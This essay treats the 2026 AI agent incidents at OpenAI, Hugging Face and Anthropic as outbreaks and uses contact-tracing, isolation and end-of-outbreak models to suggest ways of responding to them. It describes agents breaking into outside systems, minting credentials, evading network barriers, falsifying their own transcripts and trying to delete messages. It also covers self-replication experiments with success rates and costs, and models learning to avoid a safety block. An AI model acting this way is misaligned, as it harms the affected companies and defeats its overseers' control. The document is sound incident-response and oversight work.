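The revision rests mostly on experiments with Mythos 5. When Anthropic showed separate instances of the model each piece of output from the incident on its own, the instances judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, this conclusion had appeared clearly in the model's reasoning about 1 per cent of the time. Researchers also replayed the moment before the model committed to publishing its package, with and without added signs that the internet was real. The signs raised the share of replays in which the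 model acknowledged that its target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it acted outside the test environment in about 45 per cent of replays either way.

Other results favour the first account. When a line in the output said outright that a machine was on the public internet, the model never published the package by its original route, although in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it. A reminder of which systems it could touch stopped it 90 per cent of the time when given immediately before the action, and 40 per cent when given three steps earlier. Clearer prompts would therefore have helped, and Anthropic believes that a properly sealed test would have prevented all four incidents. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* takes a view between the two accounts, that the model did exactly as instructed but on a false premise, which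 it defended despite evidence against it.

Models behave differently in the same faulty test, which is the strongest reason to think that alignment played a part. Anthropic built a simulated version with no permitted solution. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so their figures may overstate the danger. But all three models faced the same test, so the test can't explain the gap between them. Anthropic attributes part of the gap to its decision to leave some alignment exercises out of Mythos 5's training, which it now considers a mistake.

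AISI's incident is also difficult to blame on misconfiguration alone, because the internet access was deliberate. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation and found that the model frequently attacked people even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Results for other companies' models were similar but less marked. It is also hard to believe that AISI's incident was a publicity stunt, because AISI is a government body with no model to sell and was reporting a failure in its own test. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, some commentators wondered whether the summer's incidents were a stunt to show off powerful products.

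The open connection explains how Anthropic's models could reach real companies, and alignment explains much of what they did there. Developers need both explanations to prevent a repeat, but responders can confirm a case without them. If the case definition had required an alignment failure, Anthropic might have counted the same events as no cases on 30 July and three on 9 September. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated. People who handle alarms could adopt a similar rule of never closing a case only because the agent wrote that nothing it touched was real.

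## Tracing what the system touched

Once responders have confirmed a case, they need to find out what else it affected and where it came from. Health services call these two searches forward and backward tracing. When someone tests positive for COVID-19, a forward tracer asks whom that person has met since becoming infectious. A backward tracer asks about earlier meetings to identify whoever passed on the virus, then traces forward from that person to find others they infected.

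### Why the source is worth finding

Backward tracing works best when a few cases cause most of the spread. Suppose ten people are ill, and one of them infects ten others while the rest infect nobody. Tracing forward from one of the first ten finds one new case on average (R = 1). But tracing back from any of the ten new cases leads to the person who infected them all, and from there to the other nine new cases.

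Endo, Leclerc and colleagues (2021), in *Implication of backward contact tracing in the presence of overdispersed transmission*, give the general rule. Let v be the standard deviation of the number of people each case infects, divided by the mean. The source of a randomly chosen case then infects, on average,

R (1 + v²)

people. In the example v is 3, which gives 10. COVID-19 spread unevenly enough for this to matter. With R at 1.2 and a plausible degree of unevenness, the source of a case infects 8.2 people on average, nearly seven times as many as a typical case. In the model that Endo and colleagues used, adding backward tracing typically prevented two to three times as many later infections as forward tracing alone.

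*The effectiveness of backward contact tracing in networks* (2020) calls backward tracing "profoundly more effective" than forward tracing. *Comparing the efficiency of forward and backward contact tracing* (2022) argues that this is not true in general, because the simulations behind the claim overestimated what contact tracing can do.

Results in practice have been mixed. In Leuven, Belgium, tracers asked students about the seven days before their symptoms instead of the usual two, and found 42 per cent more cases. *The value of manual backward contact tracing to control COVID-19 in practice* (Boelsums, van de Luitgaarden and colleagues, 2023) started from 7,448 cases in the Rotterdam area and found no new infections. The health service already knew about half of the sources, and in about 30 per cent of interviews the patient could not name a source.

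Investigators can trace AI agents through records, which are more reliable than human memory. Influence among the July agents was also very uneven. Wijk and colleagues identified one coordinating agent that, while it was active, sent about 10 per cent of all assignments on the main message board, which hundreds of agents were using. Of 30 agents they picked at random, nine had received work that originated with it. Backward tracing would have found this agent quickly, but stopping it might not have achieved much, because its share of assignments fell from about 20 per cent on 9 July to about 5 per cent on 11 July as other coordinators became more active.

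### What counts as a contact

The Rotterdam tracers counted people as close contacts if they had spent more than 15 minutes within 1.5 metres of the patient. For an AI agent, a better definition of a contact is anything that the agent could have changed or that could have changed what the agent did.

| Kind of contact | Example from July 2026 | Where tracers can look |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts and credentials used | Login credentials of 14 Hugging Face users, which an agent found in a public dataset | Login records |
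| Machines entered | 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing workers | Records of commands and network connections |
| Files left behind | Data and tools in an outside storage account | Storage records, on every service the agent reached |
| Agents it exchanged messages with | About 1,200 on the main board | The messages and the agents' transcripts |
| Copies made of the model | None reported | Records of large transfers, cloud accounts |
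| Models later trained on its output | Not known | Training records |

The direction of a contact matters because anything an agent wrote may have affected others, while anything it read may have affected the agent. Passwords are an exception, since an agent that reads one can use it to access systems it couldn't reach before.

Tracers also need a minimum threshold for what counts as contact, because a research agent may open thousands of public web pages. A sensible rule would count a page only if the agent wrote to it, overloaded it, or found a message or a credential there.

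### How two companies found the same attack

Hugging Face began tracing the agents from the victim's side. According to its technical timeline, which Schneier quotes, it recovered some of the agents' logs from the hacked application at Modal that the agents had used as a base. It matched these with its own records and sorted the 17,600 actions into about 6,280 clusters.

Hugging Face used AI for this analysis, which took hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters could not distinguish investigators from attackers and blocked requests containing real attack commands, so the company switched to an openly released model on its own machines. By 16 July it had worked out which credentials the agents had touched, but not whose agents they were.

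After the alert of 19 July, OpenAI's responders traced stored files to a single account on an outside service that OpenAI calls Organization 1. The account belonged to one of the service's users, and the agents had been keeping data and tools in it since 9 July. The files included the Hugging Face credentials that prompted OpenAI's call on 20 July. Hugging Face replied that its own investigation had also found the account and the name of OpenAI's package server.

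These links varied in strength. The shared credentials showed only that the two companies could be investigating the same event, since unrelated thieves can hold the same stolen password. The shared account was better evidence, although its password had leaked online too. The name of an internal OpenAI server is much harder to explain by coincidence.

Responders were also tracing forward inside OpenAI. In the first hours of 20 July they disabled 311 repositories (storage areas on the package server) that agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. These counts indicate how much the agents had left behind, but are of little use for measuring harm to outsiders.

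To trace what the agents had touched, OpenAI had to follow their outside connections. In its update of 28 July, OpenAI reported that the agents had used four accounts on four services during the Hugging Face incident. They used one account as a relay and staging point and another for storage, and only read data in the other two. They also used public text-sharing and screenshot sites without breaking into them.

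The search then spread beyond the July attack. One person cited in *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026) estimated that OpenAI had found about two dozen incidents by mid-September, and the count was still rising. By 26 September the company had notified more than 100 organisations, according to *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (TechSpot, 2026). *OpenAI alerts over 100 organisations of AI agent incidents* (IANS, 2026) reports that OpenAI was analysing about 50 petabytes of data and that the Hugging Face incident was still the most severe it had found.

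Outside researchers, not OpenAI, found many of these incidents. Reuters had reported that company lawyers discouraged the Hugging Face investigators from looking into other incidents, though OpenAI denies this. Any tracer must decide which contacts to follow and when to stop. A company tracing its own agents has an interest in stopping early, which is a good reason to have someone else check that decision.

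### Contaminated surfaces and inherited infection

On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model regained administrator access to OpenAI's package server. They used keys and code that agents from earlier runs had left in a part of the server that required no password to read. The two groups did not need to exchange messages, so someone who traced only the agents' conversations would have missed the connection.

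Norovirus can spread in a similar way, when people pick it up from a door handle without meeting the person who contaminated it. But the virus on a door handle eventually dies, whereas a file stays usable until someone deletes it or makes it worthless. Deleting a stolen access key may not be enough if an agent has copied it elsewhere, so responders also have to revoke it. A leftover key does nothing until an agent recognises it and chooses to use it, so more capable models are probably more susceptible.

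Agents had also replaced a trusted piece of software on the server with their own version. OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload ran this version, but responders still had to find it, just as outbreak investigators may need to find a contaminated surface that infected nobody.

Training may have provided another indirect route. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) uses a talk by OpenAI to date the start of the research model's training to 11 June. The first message board was active until early July, so the model trained for about three weeks with access to what earlier agents had written. After OpenAI erased that board, agents running on this model set up a new one by a different method.

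This looks like an infection acquired before birth, and OpenAI's review of its training records offers some support for the comparison. Agents occasionally improvised ways to communicate during training, and training then reinforced this behaviour. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as agents sharing restricted data, rose sharply.

This does not prove that the model learned the habit from the old board. OpenAI believes the behaviour developed from training with a legitimate tool for working with other agents, and the agents in May had invented their board without an example. The best test would be to retrain the same model without access to the board and compare the two versions, but this would be expensive.

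The comparison with inherited infection also has limits. Doctors can often test a newborn for a particular germ, but a habit learned in training is part of the model's weights, and investigators look for it mainly in what the model writes and does. An infected mother does not always infect her child, but every exact copy of the model has the habit.

The habit could also spread to later models that are built from the same weights or trained on the first model's output. OpenAI stopped the models derived from its research model, but the investigation by Wijk and colleagues did not cover whether that model would have produced training data for future products. To trace this spread, a developer needs a family tree of its models that records when each was trained, which shared systems it could reach, and which other models' output it learned from.

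### Better records, but less reliable ones

Wijk and colleagues could trace messages to the agents that wrote them and the agents that read them, whereas COVID-19 contact tracers could not list everyone who had breathed the same air. Investigating is also easier when many agents run on exact copies of one model. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the same research model, so when investigators found a trick in one transcript, they had good reason to search for it in the rest.

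But an agent can alter the evidence itself. Some of the July agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, whereas a patient may lie to a contact tracer but usually can't rewrite the laboratory's results. Most transcripts were also missing a little of the agent's activity, partly because virtual computers had been reset. The investigators estimate that they had slightly over 90 per cent of the activity on the board. By the time OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, agents had gained powers that could have let them edit it. The investigators saw agents try to delete messages but never saw one succeed.

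The evidence also belongs to many organisations, and each sees only its own part. Hugging Face could reconstruct the attack in detail partly because it recovered logs from someone else's machine. The evidence could still be misleading. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that the hacked application at Modal was labelled with the name of a known security test, CyberGym, but an unknown third party had put it there. Hugging Face had to correct its account on 30 July.

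Public records can fill some gaps. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* reports that outside researchers found about 17,000 posts by agents on a disused German wiki and rebuilt the deleted pages from its edit history. Other traces turned up on a teacher's chemistry wiki and in a public web log at Vanderbilt University. Fortune (2026) reports that agents' requests had exposed one user's access key in that log. Tracers following an escaped copy might have only scattered records like these.

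### Agent identifiers

The wiki shows how hard it is to recognise an agent from outside. The agents posted under more than 3,700 names, and about 98.5 per cent of the edits came from addresses belonging to Microsoft's cloud service, which has very many customers. Roughly half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026), but anybody can choose such a name. Neither the names nor the addresses show how many agents there were or which run each belonged to.

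An agent identifier would work more like a vehicle's number plate. The operator would give each run a unique code and attach it to everything the agent sent, with a digital signature to prevent forgery. A website would record the code without learning anything about the user, and the operator would keep a private list that matched codes to runs. With a code in its logs, Hugging Face could have called OpenAI as soon as it noticed the intrusion.

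Such identifiers are most likely to fail in the cases that matter most. The July agents reached the internet by a route OpenAI had not intended and then worked through other people's machines, so a code added on the intended route would probably not have reached Hugging Face. Identifiers would be far more useful for ordinary agents that overstep while using permitted internet access, as some agents in OpenAI's wider review did.

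Identifiers inside a company are easier to introduce and would have helped more in July. OpenAI had given many agents the same credential for its package server, which made it harder to tell from the server's records which agent had done what. It removed the shared credential from new research workloads on 5 and 6 July, as part of repairing the server. Dubach recommends short-lived identities for each evaluation.

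### How long to keep logs

Investigators need records to trace what a system touched. Dubach wants operators to log models' actions, logins and network connections with timestamps from a single clock, and wants each organisation involved to keep logs from which the others can reconstruct events. Without timestamps, investigators have to estimate when actions happened. Wijk and colleagues had to do this because the transcripts they received had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. They checked their method against 20 actions for which OpenAI had retrieved the exact time.

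The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep the logs of "high-risk" systems for at least six months. That category depends mainly on how a system is used and would not normally include a research model in an internal test. Six months would also be too short. Anthropic's earliest known incident took place in January 2026 and its staff found it in August, by which time a company that kept logs for the minimum period could have deleted them. A year would have covered every incident described so far, with some margin.

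Large developers can afford this. Cloud storage typically costs two cents per gigabyte a month, so keeping 50 petabytes costs about $1 million a month, and rarely used archives cost much less. Privacy is a stronger objection, because transcripts can contain personal data. In September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users. The agents had access to the images because the company uses some customers' data in training.

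A reasonable compromise would be to delete most full transcripts after a few months but keep a basic record of each run for longer, with its identifier, the accounts and machines it used, and the times. Developers could then tell an affected organisation which agent had reached it and when, though usually not why. They would still need to keep the full transcripts of any run under investigation. They would also need to keep the shared servers' records, since agents from other runs had left the keys used on 19 July.

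## Isolating the system and deciding when to lift the isolation

Responders have to isolate the machines, accounts and models that an incident may have affected, usually before tracing has identified them all, and later decide when to reconnect them. In early July 2026 OpenAI isolated too little and reconnected too soon. It rebuilt one server and resumed its evaluations on 7 July, and its agents were back on the internet shortly after midnight.

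### From one run to a family of models

A developer that runs a model on its own machines has at least six ways to isolate it, listed here from narrow to wide.

| Measure | What it stops | What it leaves | When OpenAI did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a run | The agents in that run | Other runs, and anything the agents left behind | Not on 27 June; from 19 July |
| Revoke credentials | Access through known accounts | Access through accounts nobody has found | 5 July, and again on 20 July |
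| Cut network access | Contact with outside computers | Activity inside the company | 20 July |
| Stop every copy of the model | Everything the model does on the developer's machines | Models built from it | Reported complete by 23 July, actually 29 July |
| Lock the weights | Anyone restarting the model | Copies that someone made earlier | By 23 July |
| Suspend derived models | Behaviour they may have inherited | Models that nobody knows are related | 25 July |

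Stopping a run does little harm, since staff can usually start it again, but each of the other measures has a weakness that showed up in July. Revoking credentials works only if the agents can't make new ones. The agents of 19 July could, because they had found the key that OpenAI's package server used to sign its credentials. Responders in that position have to replace the signing key.

Network barriers fail similarly if the system they contain can change them. OpenAI reports that on 19 July agents set up public connections that may have exposed a small part of its research systems to the internet. The next day, the company blocked all outbound access from its research workloads, then added controls to prevent anyone from creating such connections again.

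To lock the research model's weights, OpenAI moved the files to restricted storage, removed the copies from their original locations and began encrypting the files with new keys. This protects against thieves, AI agents and employees who might restart the model by mistake, but it does nothing about any copy that has already left OpenAI's systems.

Suspending the derived models was closer to quarantine than to isolation. OpenAI knew that its research model had attacked Hugging Face, whereas the models built from it had only been exposed, meaning they might have inherited the behaviour.

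OpenAI began with narrow measures, revoking credentials on 5 July, and did not take the widest ones until 25 July. Starting with the widest measures is safer when agents work this fast, because an unnecessary pause wastes some working time, while a missed agent can cause another company to lose its data. OpenAI came closer to this approach after 20 July. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused its leading models in all research runs that could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, then cleared the workloads one by one.

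Gruetzemacher distinguishes two ways of isolating a system. Circuit breakers are automatic and easy to reset, like the rules that halt trading when share prices fall too fast, and they suit accidents. If a breaker itself fails, it should leave the system disconnected. Against an AI that is working to undermine human control, Gruetzemacher recommends deliberate steps of increasing severity, each of which stays in place until someone has verified that the threat is gone. The July agents fall somewhere between the two. They worked hard to get round barriers but were not trying to escape OpenAI. An automatic stop would have suited them, followed by a restart that required verification. (Measures that reach beyond one company's machines usually need a government's authority.)

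### Why an escaped copy is different

All six measures depend on the developer controlling the machines the model runs on. In a case of remote action, the developer does control them, so stopping the model stops every agent at once, including undetected ones. OpenAI could have stopped the about 700 agents that took part in the attack on Hugging Face without finding each one. Someone would still have had to remove the programs the agents had left on Hugging Face's machines and replace the stolen passwords.

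Responders have to disable every escaped copy separately, and this quickly gets harder as the number of copies grows. If they have a 99 per cent chance of finding any given copy, they have only a 37 per cent chance of finding all of 100. If there are 2,000 copies, they will probably miss about 20.

However, they do not have to find them all at once. Health services never found every SARS case at once, and only had to isolate patients quickly enough that each infected, on average, fewer than one other person.

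### When isolation is enough

Fraser and colleagues worked out when isolating the sick will end an outbreak. Suppose each case would infect R0 others if nobody intervened. A share θ of those infections happen before anyone can tell that the person is ill, and isolation cannot prevent them. Of the rest, isolation stops a share ε. The infections that still occur are

R = R0 × θ + R0 × (1 − θ) × (1 − ε)

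which simplifies to

R = R0 × (1 − ε(1 − θ))

If isolation is perfect (ε = 1), R is R0 × θ, the number of people a case infects before anyone notices. The outbreak shrinks if that number is below 1, which means θ is less than 1/R0.

If R0 is 3 and a fifth of transmission is hidden (θ = 0.2), perfect isolation brings R down to 0.6 and the outbreak dies out. If half is hidden (θ = 0.5), R is 1.5 and the outbreak keeps growing, however strictly hospitals isolate their patients. Imperfect isolation can fail even when θ is low. With θ at 0.2, isolation that stops only three quarters of the transmission that isn't hidden leaves R at 1.2.

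Fraser and colleagues estimated R0 and θ for four diseases. Multiplying the two gives the best result that isolation alone could achieve.

| Disease | R0 | θ | R with perfect isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 2 to 4 | Below 0.11 | Below 0.44 |
| Smallpox | 4 to 10 | 0 to 0.2 | 0 to 2 |
| Pandemic influenza | Up to 21 | 0.3 to 0.5 | Up to about 10 |
| HIV | Up to about 5 | Above 0.8 | Up to about 5 |

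Of the four diseases, only SARS would be reliably controlled by isolation alone. For smallpox, health services might also need to trace contacts. The very high upper estimate of influenza's R0 comes from one outbreak in a boarding school, but even with a much lower R0, influenza would be hard to manage because so much of its transmission is hidden.

Delays increase θ. If patients wait two days before going to hospital, as many did in Hong Kong in 2003, the infections they cause in those two days also count towards it.

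The formula's θ and R have to be measured at the same time, which is easy to get wrong. *Time from Symptom Onset to Hospitalisation of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Cases* points out that the hidden share rises whenever health services get better at isolating people with obvious symptoms, because fewer of the visible infections are left. In the last SARS-like example above, where R is 1.2, half of the remaining infections are hidden, so perfect isolation would bring R down to 0.6. Someone who combined that half with the original R0 of 3 would get 1.5 and wrongly conclude that isolation could not work.

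### R0 and θ for software

For escaped copies, R0 would be the average number of working copies that each copy sets up if nobody interferes, and θ would be the share of those it sets up before anyone detects it. The comparison is imperfect because people recover or die, which limits how many others they infect, whereas a copy can keep making copies for as long as its machine runs, so its R0 has no obvious upper limit.

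The product R0 × θ is easier to work with, since it is just the number of copies that a copy makes before someone finds it. If it makes a new one every T hours, and responders take D hours on average to find it and shut it down, then

R ≈ D / T

and the population shrinks only if responders are faster than the copying.

We can get some idea of T from laboratory tests. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) had AI agents break into test servers and install working copies of a model there. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes. The paper cites a median of ten days for a company to detect an intrusion. A copy that found a new machine every hour would make 240 copies in that time.

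No real copy would find targets that reliably, so 240 is not an estimate of R. Nobody has measured R0 or θ outside the laboratory, because no outbreak has been publicly confirmed. Laboratory tests can't supply these values because they measure how often a model succeeds against a machine that researchers have given it. R0 also depends on how many suitable machines the model could find by itself, and θ depends on how closely the owners of those machines are watching, which varies between companies.

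### Faster than a disease, slower than a worm

OpenAI's agents returned to the internet on 8 July, and the alert that made OpenAI stop them came 11 days later. The delay did limited harm because the agents were not copying themselves. If a single copy became two after a day and the number kept doubling daily, there would be 2,048 copies after 11 days.

Computer worms have spread much faster than this. Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2003), in *Internet Quarantine*, recall that Code Red infected hundreds of thousands of machines in 2001, and that finding, containing and repairing each one was enormously expensive. Slammer, a worm of January 2003, at first doubled about every 8.5 seconds and reached most of the vulnerable machines on the internet within ten minutes. Ten doublings turn one case into about 1,000:

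| | Doubling time | Time from one case to about 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| SARS in Hong Kong, if nobody had intervened | 2 to 6 days | 3 weeks to 2 months |
| Model copies that double daily (illustration) | 1 day | 10 days |
| Model copies that double hourly (illustration) | 1 hour | 10 hours |
| Code Red | 23 to 37 minutes, depending on the estimate | About 4 to 6 hours |
| Slammer | 8.5 seconds | About a minute and a half |

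Slammer spread too fast for people to contain it in its first minutes, so only an automatic defence already in place would have been fast enough.

Copies of a language model could not spread at that speed because they are too big. Slammer fitted into a single packet of about 400 bytes, while the larger of the two main models that Air and colleagues tested takes up about 119 gigabytes. Sending that much data takes about 16 minutes on a connection of one gigabit per second. The transfer is also conspicuous, at least on a network where nobody normally moves files that large.

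In other ways, worms are easier to contain than AI systems. Slammer's traffic all looked alike, so network operators could block it with a simple filter. The AI copies in the laboratory tests had no such common feature. Agents moved the weights in several ways, set up each new machine differently, and in one demonstration exploited a different weakness on each machine. Code Red slowed considerably once the flaw it used was repaired, but an AI system might just try another flaw.

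### Whether copies could keep going

An escaped copy is a lasting problem only if it can keep finding machines to run on. In 2024 METR described "rogue replication", in which agents acquire resources and evade shutdown, as a distinct kind of threat. The warning was about later models, since no model at the time could complete every step.

In 2025, Black, Stickland and colleagues tested five leading models on the components of self-replication: obtaining resources, getting the weights out, installing them on new machines and staying there. They concluded that none was yet a credible threat, although the models succeeded at many of the components and were improving quickly. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) set a stricter test, in which a system had to produce a separate, running copy that could do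 everything the original could. One openly released model succeeded in 70 per cent of attempts, but the researchers had given it access to the target machine.

In 2026, Air and colleagues removed that help by requiring agents to break into a computer before copying a model onto it. Excluding runs in which a model refused the task, Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) produced a working copy in 6 per cent of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) did so in 81 per cent. OpenAI's models went from 0 to 33 per cent in seven months. Both companies' models copied the weights of Qwen, an openly released model, because they had no access to their own. A small version of Qwen that runs on a single data-centre chip copied itself in 33 per cent of runs. In a separate demonstration, it spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India within 2 hours and 41 minutes, after a single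 initial instruction. The researchers then ended the experiment, but the last copy was working and could have continued.

If every copy made exactly one attempt, these success rates would be reproduction numbers. R would be 0.33 for the small Qwen model, and the population would soon die out. It would grow only if each copy made more than three attempts on average. The larger Qwen model succeeded in 19 per cent of runs on its first target, but its copies succeeded in only 9 and then 6 per cent on later ones, so they might need as many as 17 attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 would need only two, though for any of these models each attempt requires another suitable machine.

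Copies would probably not do as well outside the laboratory. The researchers gave the agents the address of each target, which had one simple weakness and none of the usual defences. The target also needed powerful chips, which few servers reachable from the internet have. Air and colleagues think finding such servers is probably the main obstacle.

However, it is no longer necessary to assume that the target has poor security. Two months after the paper appeared, OpenAI's agents broke into a real company's working systems by exploiting previously unknown flaws. They took no weights with them, but they showed that a model could do the hardest part of the break-in even when the target was not an easy one. All the models in the 2026 tests are also well behind the best ones now available.

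Hardware and money are the more durable obstacles. Renting a machine for the small Qwen model costs about $1 to $2 an hour, so running 2,048 copies would cost roughly $50,000 to $100,000 a day. If the population doubled every day, so would the daily bill. Running copies on stolen machines would avoid the bill, but the owners might notice. The leading companies' models need much more hardware than Qwen, and someone or something would first have to copy their weights out of the companies' systems.

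Small, openly released models could therefore probably sustain themselves sooner than the most capable ones. This is only partly reassuring, because nobody has to steal an open model's weights, and a criminal could start the process deliberately.

An AI system would also have to attempt self-replication. By the end of 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts in its tests, although models' measured ability had risen from 5 to 60 per cent in two years. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic has removed replication from the thresholds that trigger one of its higher levels of protection, and OpenAI has moved it to a category that no longer delays a release. Given how quickly success rates rose in 2026, both companies should reconsider these changes.

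### Declaring an incident over

WHO declares an Ebola outbreak over if no new case appears within 42 days after the last patient tests negative for a second time or is buried. This is twice the maximum incubation period, the time between infection and first symptoms, which is about 21 days for Ebola. One period would be enough if tracers had found every contact, and the second allows for a case they missed. WHO's 20-day rule for SARS followed the same logic.

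The rule can still fail. WHO declared Liberia free of Ebola in May 2015, and new cases appeared at the end of June. The virus can survive for months in some people who have recovered, much longer than the incubation period the rule is based on.

Software has no maximum incubation period. The keys that OpenAI's agents picked up on 19 July would still have worked a year later if nobody had replaced them, and a copy of a model on a disconnected disk can remain usable indefinitely.

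How much a quiet period proves therefore depends on how likely responders are to notice a surviving copy. If they have a probability p of detecting it on any given day, the chance that it stays unnoticed for t days is

(1 − p)ᵗ

If an escaped copy has a 10 per cent chance of being detected each day, it has about a 1 per cent chance of going unnoticed for 42 days, so a 42-day period with no detections is strong evidence that no copies remain. If the daily chance is only 1 per cent, a copy has a 66 per cent chance of going unnoticed for that long, and the same result is little evidence. Doctors know roughly how soon a person infected with Ebola will fall ill, but nobody knows the daily chance of detecting an escaped copy, and a system that deliberately stayed dormant could bring it close to zero.

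Gruetzemacher distinguishes containing a system from neutralising it, and warns that lifting containment before the threat is gone recreates the original situation. The July incident was much milder than those the framework covers, but it followed this pattern because OpenAI had closed one route to the internet without changing the agents' tasks or tendencies.

Instead of waiting for a fixed number of days, a developer could require four kinds of evidence before it declares an incident over:

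- It can account for every copy of the weights, and a second team, using a different method from the first, has found no version still running. The version that OpenAI overlooked until 29 July shows why a second search is needed.
- Staff have replaced every credential the agents could have read, and rebuilt the machines they controlled from clean software.
- Investigators can explain what the agents did and why, can reproduce it in a sealed environment, and have shown there that the repair prevents it.
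- Monitors have detected a realistic imitation of the incident that someone planted without warning. Repeating this test would also give an estimate of p.

These conditions are demanding but achievable for remote action. The developer can't meet the first one for an escaped copy, because it can't search other people's machines. The best available approach may be to declare the incident over in one area at a time, as WHO did with Toronto and then Taiwan. Each cloud provider could search its own machines and announce when they were clear, and other providers could then treat its traffic as normal again.

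### What OpenAI and Anthropic required before restarting

In the summer of 2026, both companies paused some of their work, including reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for its results. They had resumed much of the paused work by the end of August.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| What it paused | Many research runs that used its leading models, and two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Outside partners' cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, its own tests briefly, and riskier training environments for several weeks |
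| How it restarted | One workload at a time | Once new safeguards were in place, with manual review for some environments |
| What happens at a serious alarm | Staff pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false | In tests, a classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person |
| Tasks that may be impossible | It trains models to recognise them and stop | Testers should confirm in advance that a solution exists |
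| Still paused in the second half of August | Its largest planned training run, and many workloads for its Astra model | Some high-risk training environments |

OpenAI's two-week pause was only partly a response to the July incident. The company had also found preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, at which OpenAI's own rules required a pause. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company called its new safeguards "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". This was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety, but because the pause had more than one cause, its length is weak evidence of how long it takes to recover from an incident like July's.

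Anthropic asks its partners to check before every evaluation that the sandbox has no internet access. It also asks them to have the model try to break out under close supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. Prompts must give limits as instructions rather than descriptions, for example by telling the model not to use the internet instead of telling it that it has no access. Before restarting its own tests, Anthropic searched recent transcripts for escapes. It found no case of a model breaking through its sandbox to reach forbidden outside systems, but found several faulty configurations that models had made use of.

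The automatic block is a big advantage over OpenAI's 30-minute rule, since the July agents could do a lot in half an hour. But clearing each workload separately, as OpenAI does, better suits an incident in which agents moved between systems that staff had thought were unconnected.

A block can cause problems in training, because a model might learn to avoid triggering it. Anthropic says it modified the version it uses in training to avoid rewarding evasion. If this change doesn't work, alarms will become rarer while the behaviour continues, and staff waiting for a quiet period before lifting the remaining restrictions could mistake the drop in alarms for success.

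According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was close to stopping altogether. Each company decided for itself when its conditions had been met. OpenAI's largest training run was to wait until smaller ones had provided more evidence that its models behaved as intended, but OpenAI did not say how much evidence would be enough.

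Showing that a model is safe to restart may take a great deal of testing. If a model misbehaves in none of 300 test runs, its true rate of misbehaviour could still be as high as 1 per cent, or 200 agents in an evaluation with 20,000. A developer would need about 60,000 clean runs to be reasonably confident that fewer than one agent in such an evaluation would misbehave. Few companies will test that much before every restart, so the sandbox has to be strong enough to hold the agents that the tests missed.

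## Who may order computing power shut down, and at what cost

A developer can isolate its own models without anyone's permission. If it refuses, or no longer controls the machines a model runs on, someone else needs the legal power to act. Public health law has long dealt with this problem, because some people refuse to isolate and some owners refuse to close contaminated buildings.

In England, the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984 lets a local council ask a magistrate to order a person into isolation or quarantine, or to close premises. The magistrate must be satisfied that the person or premises could significantly harm other people's health, and that the order is necessary to reduce the risk. An order to isolate or quarantine someone lasts at most 28 days unless a magistrate renews it, and anyone affected can ask the court to change or cancel it.

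In an emergency, ministers can act without going to court first. In March 2020 they used the Public Health (Control of Disease) Act 1984 to close shops and restaurants across England because of COVID-19. But ministers had to review the restrictions every 21 days, and they were due to expire after six months.

Quarantine law has four main safeguards: a measure must be necessary, it must be proportionate to the danger, it must end on a fixed date unless renewed, and the people affected must be able to challenge it. AI shutdown powers need the same safeguards because officials using them also have to act on incomplete evidence, often against people who have done nothing wrong.

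### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a shutdown bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face incident. The bill would apply to an AI system if its development took more than $100 million of computing power at US cloud prices and the company running it offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year.

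A covered company would have to be able to stop its model from running, cut off particular users or all of them, and shut the system down. When writing the detailed rules, the department would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing the system, disabling one of its abilities, and moving services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version.

The Homeland Security Secretary could issue an emergency order after determining that one of four kinds of incident had occurred:

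- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- It hides an ability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a "loss-of-control scenario".

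Only the second of these requires any harm. *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026) describes loss of control as a risky action that the developer did not intend, but the bill's text does not require the action to be risky. Read literally, the text would cover a customer-service agent that gives out unauthorised refunds, though the requirement that an order be proportionate would probably rule out a full shutdown.

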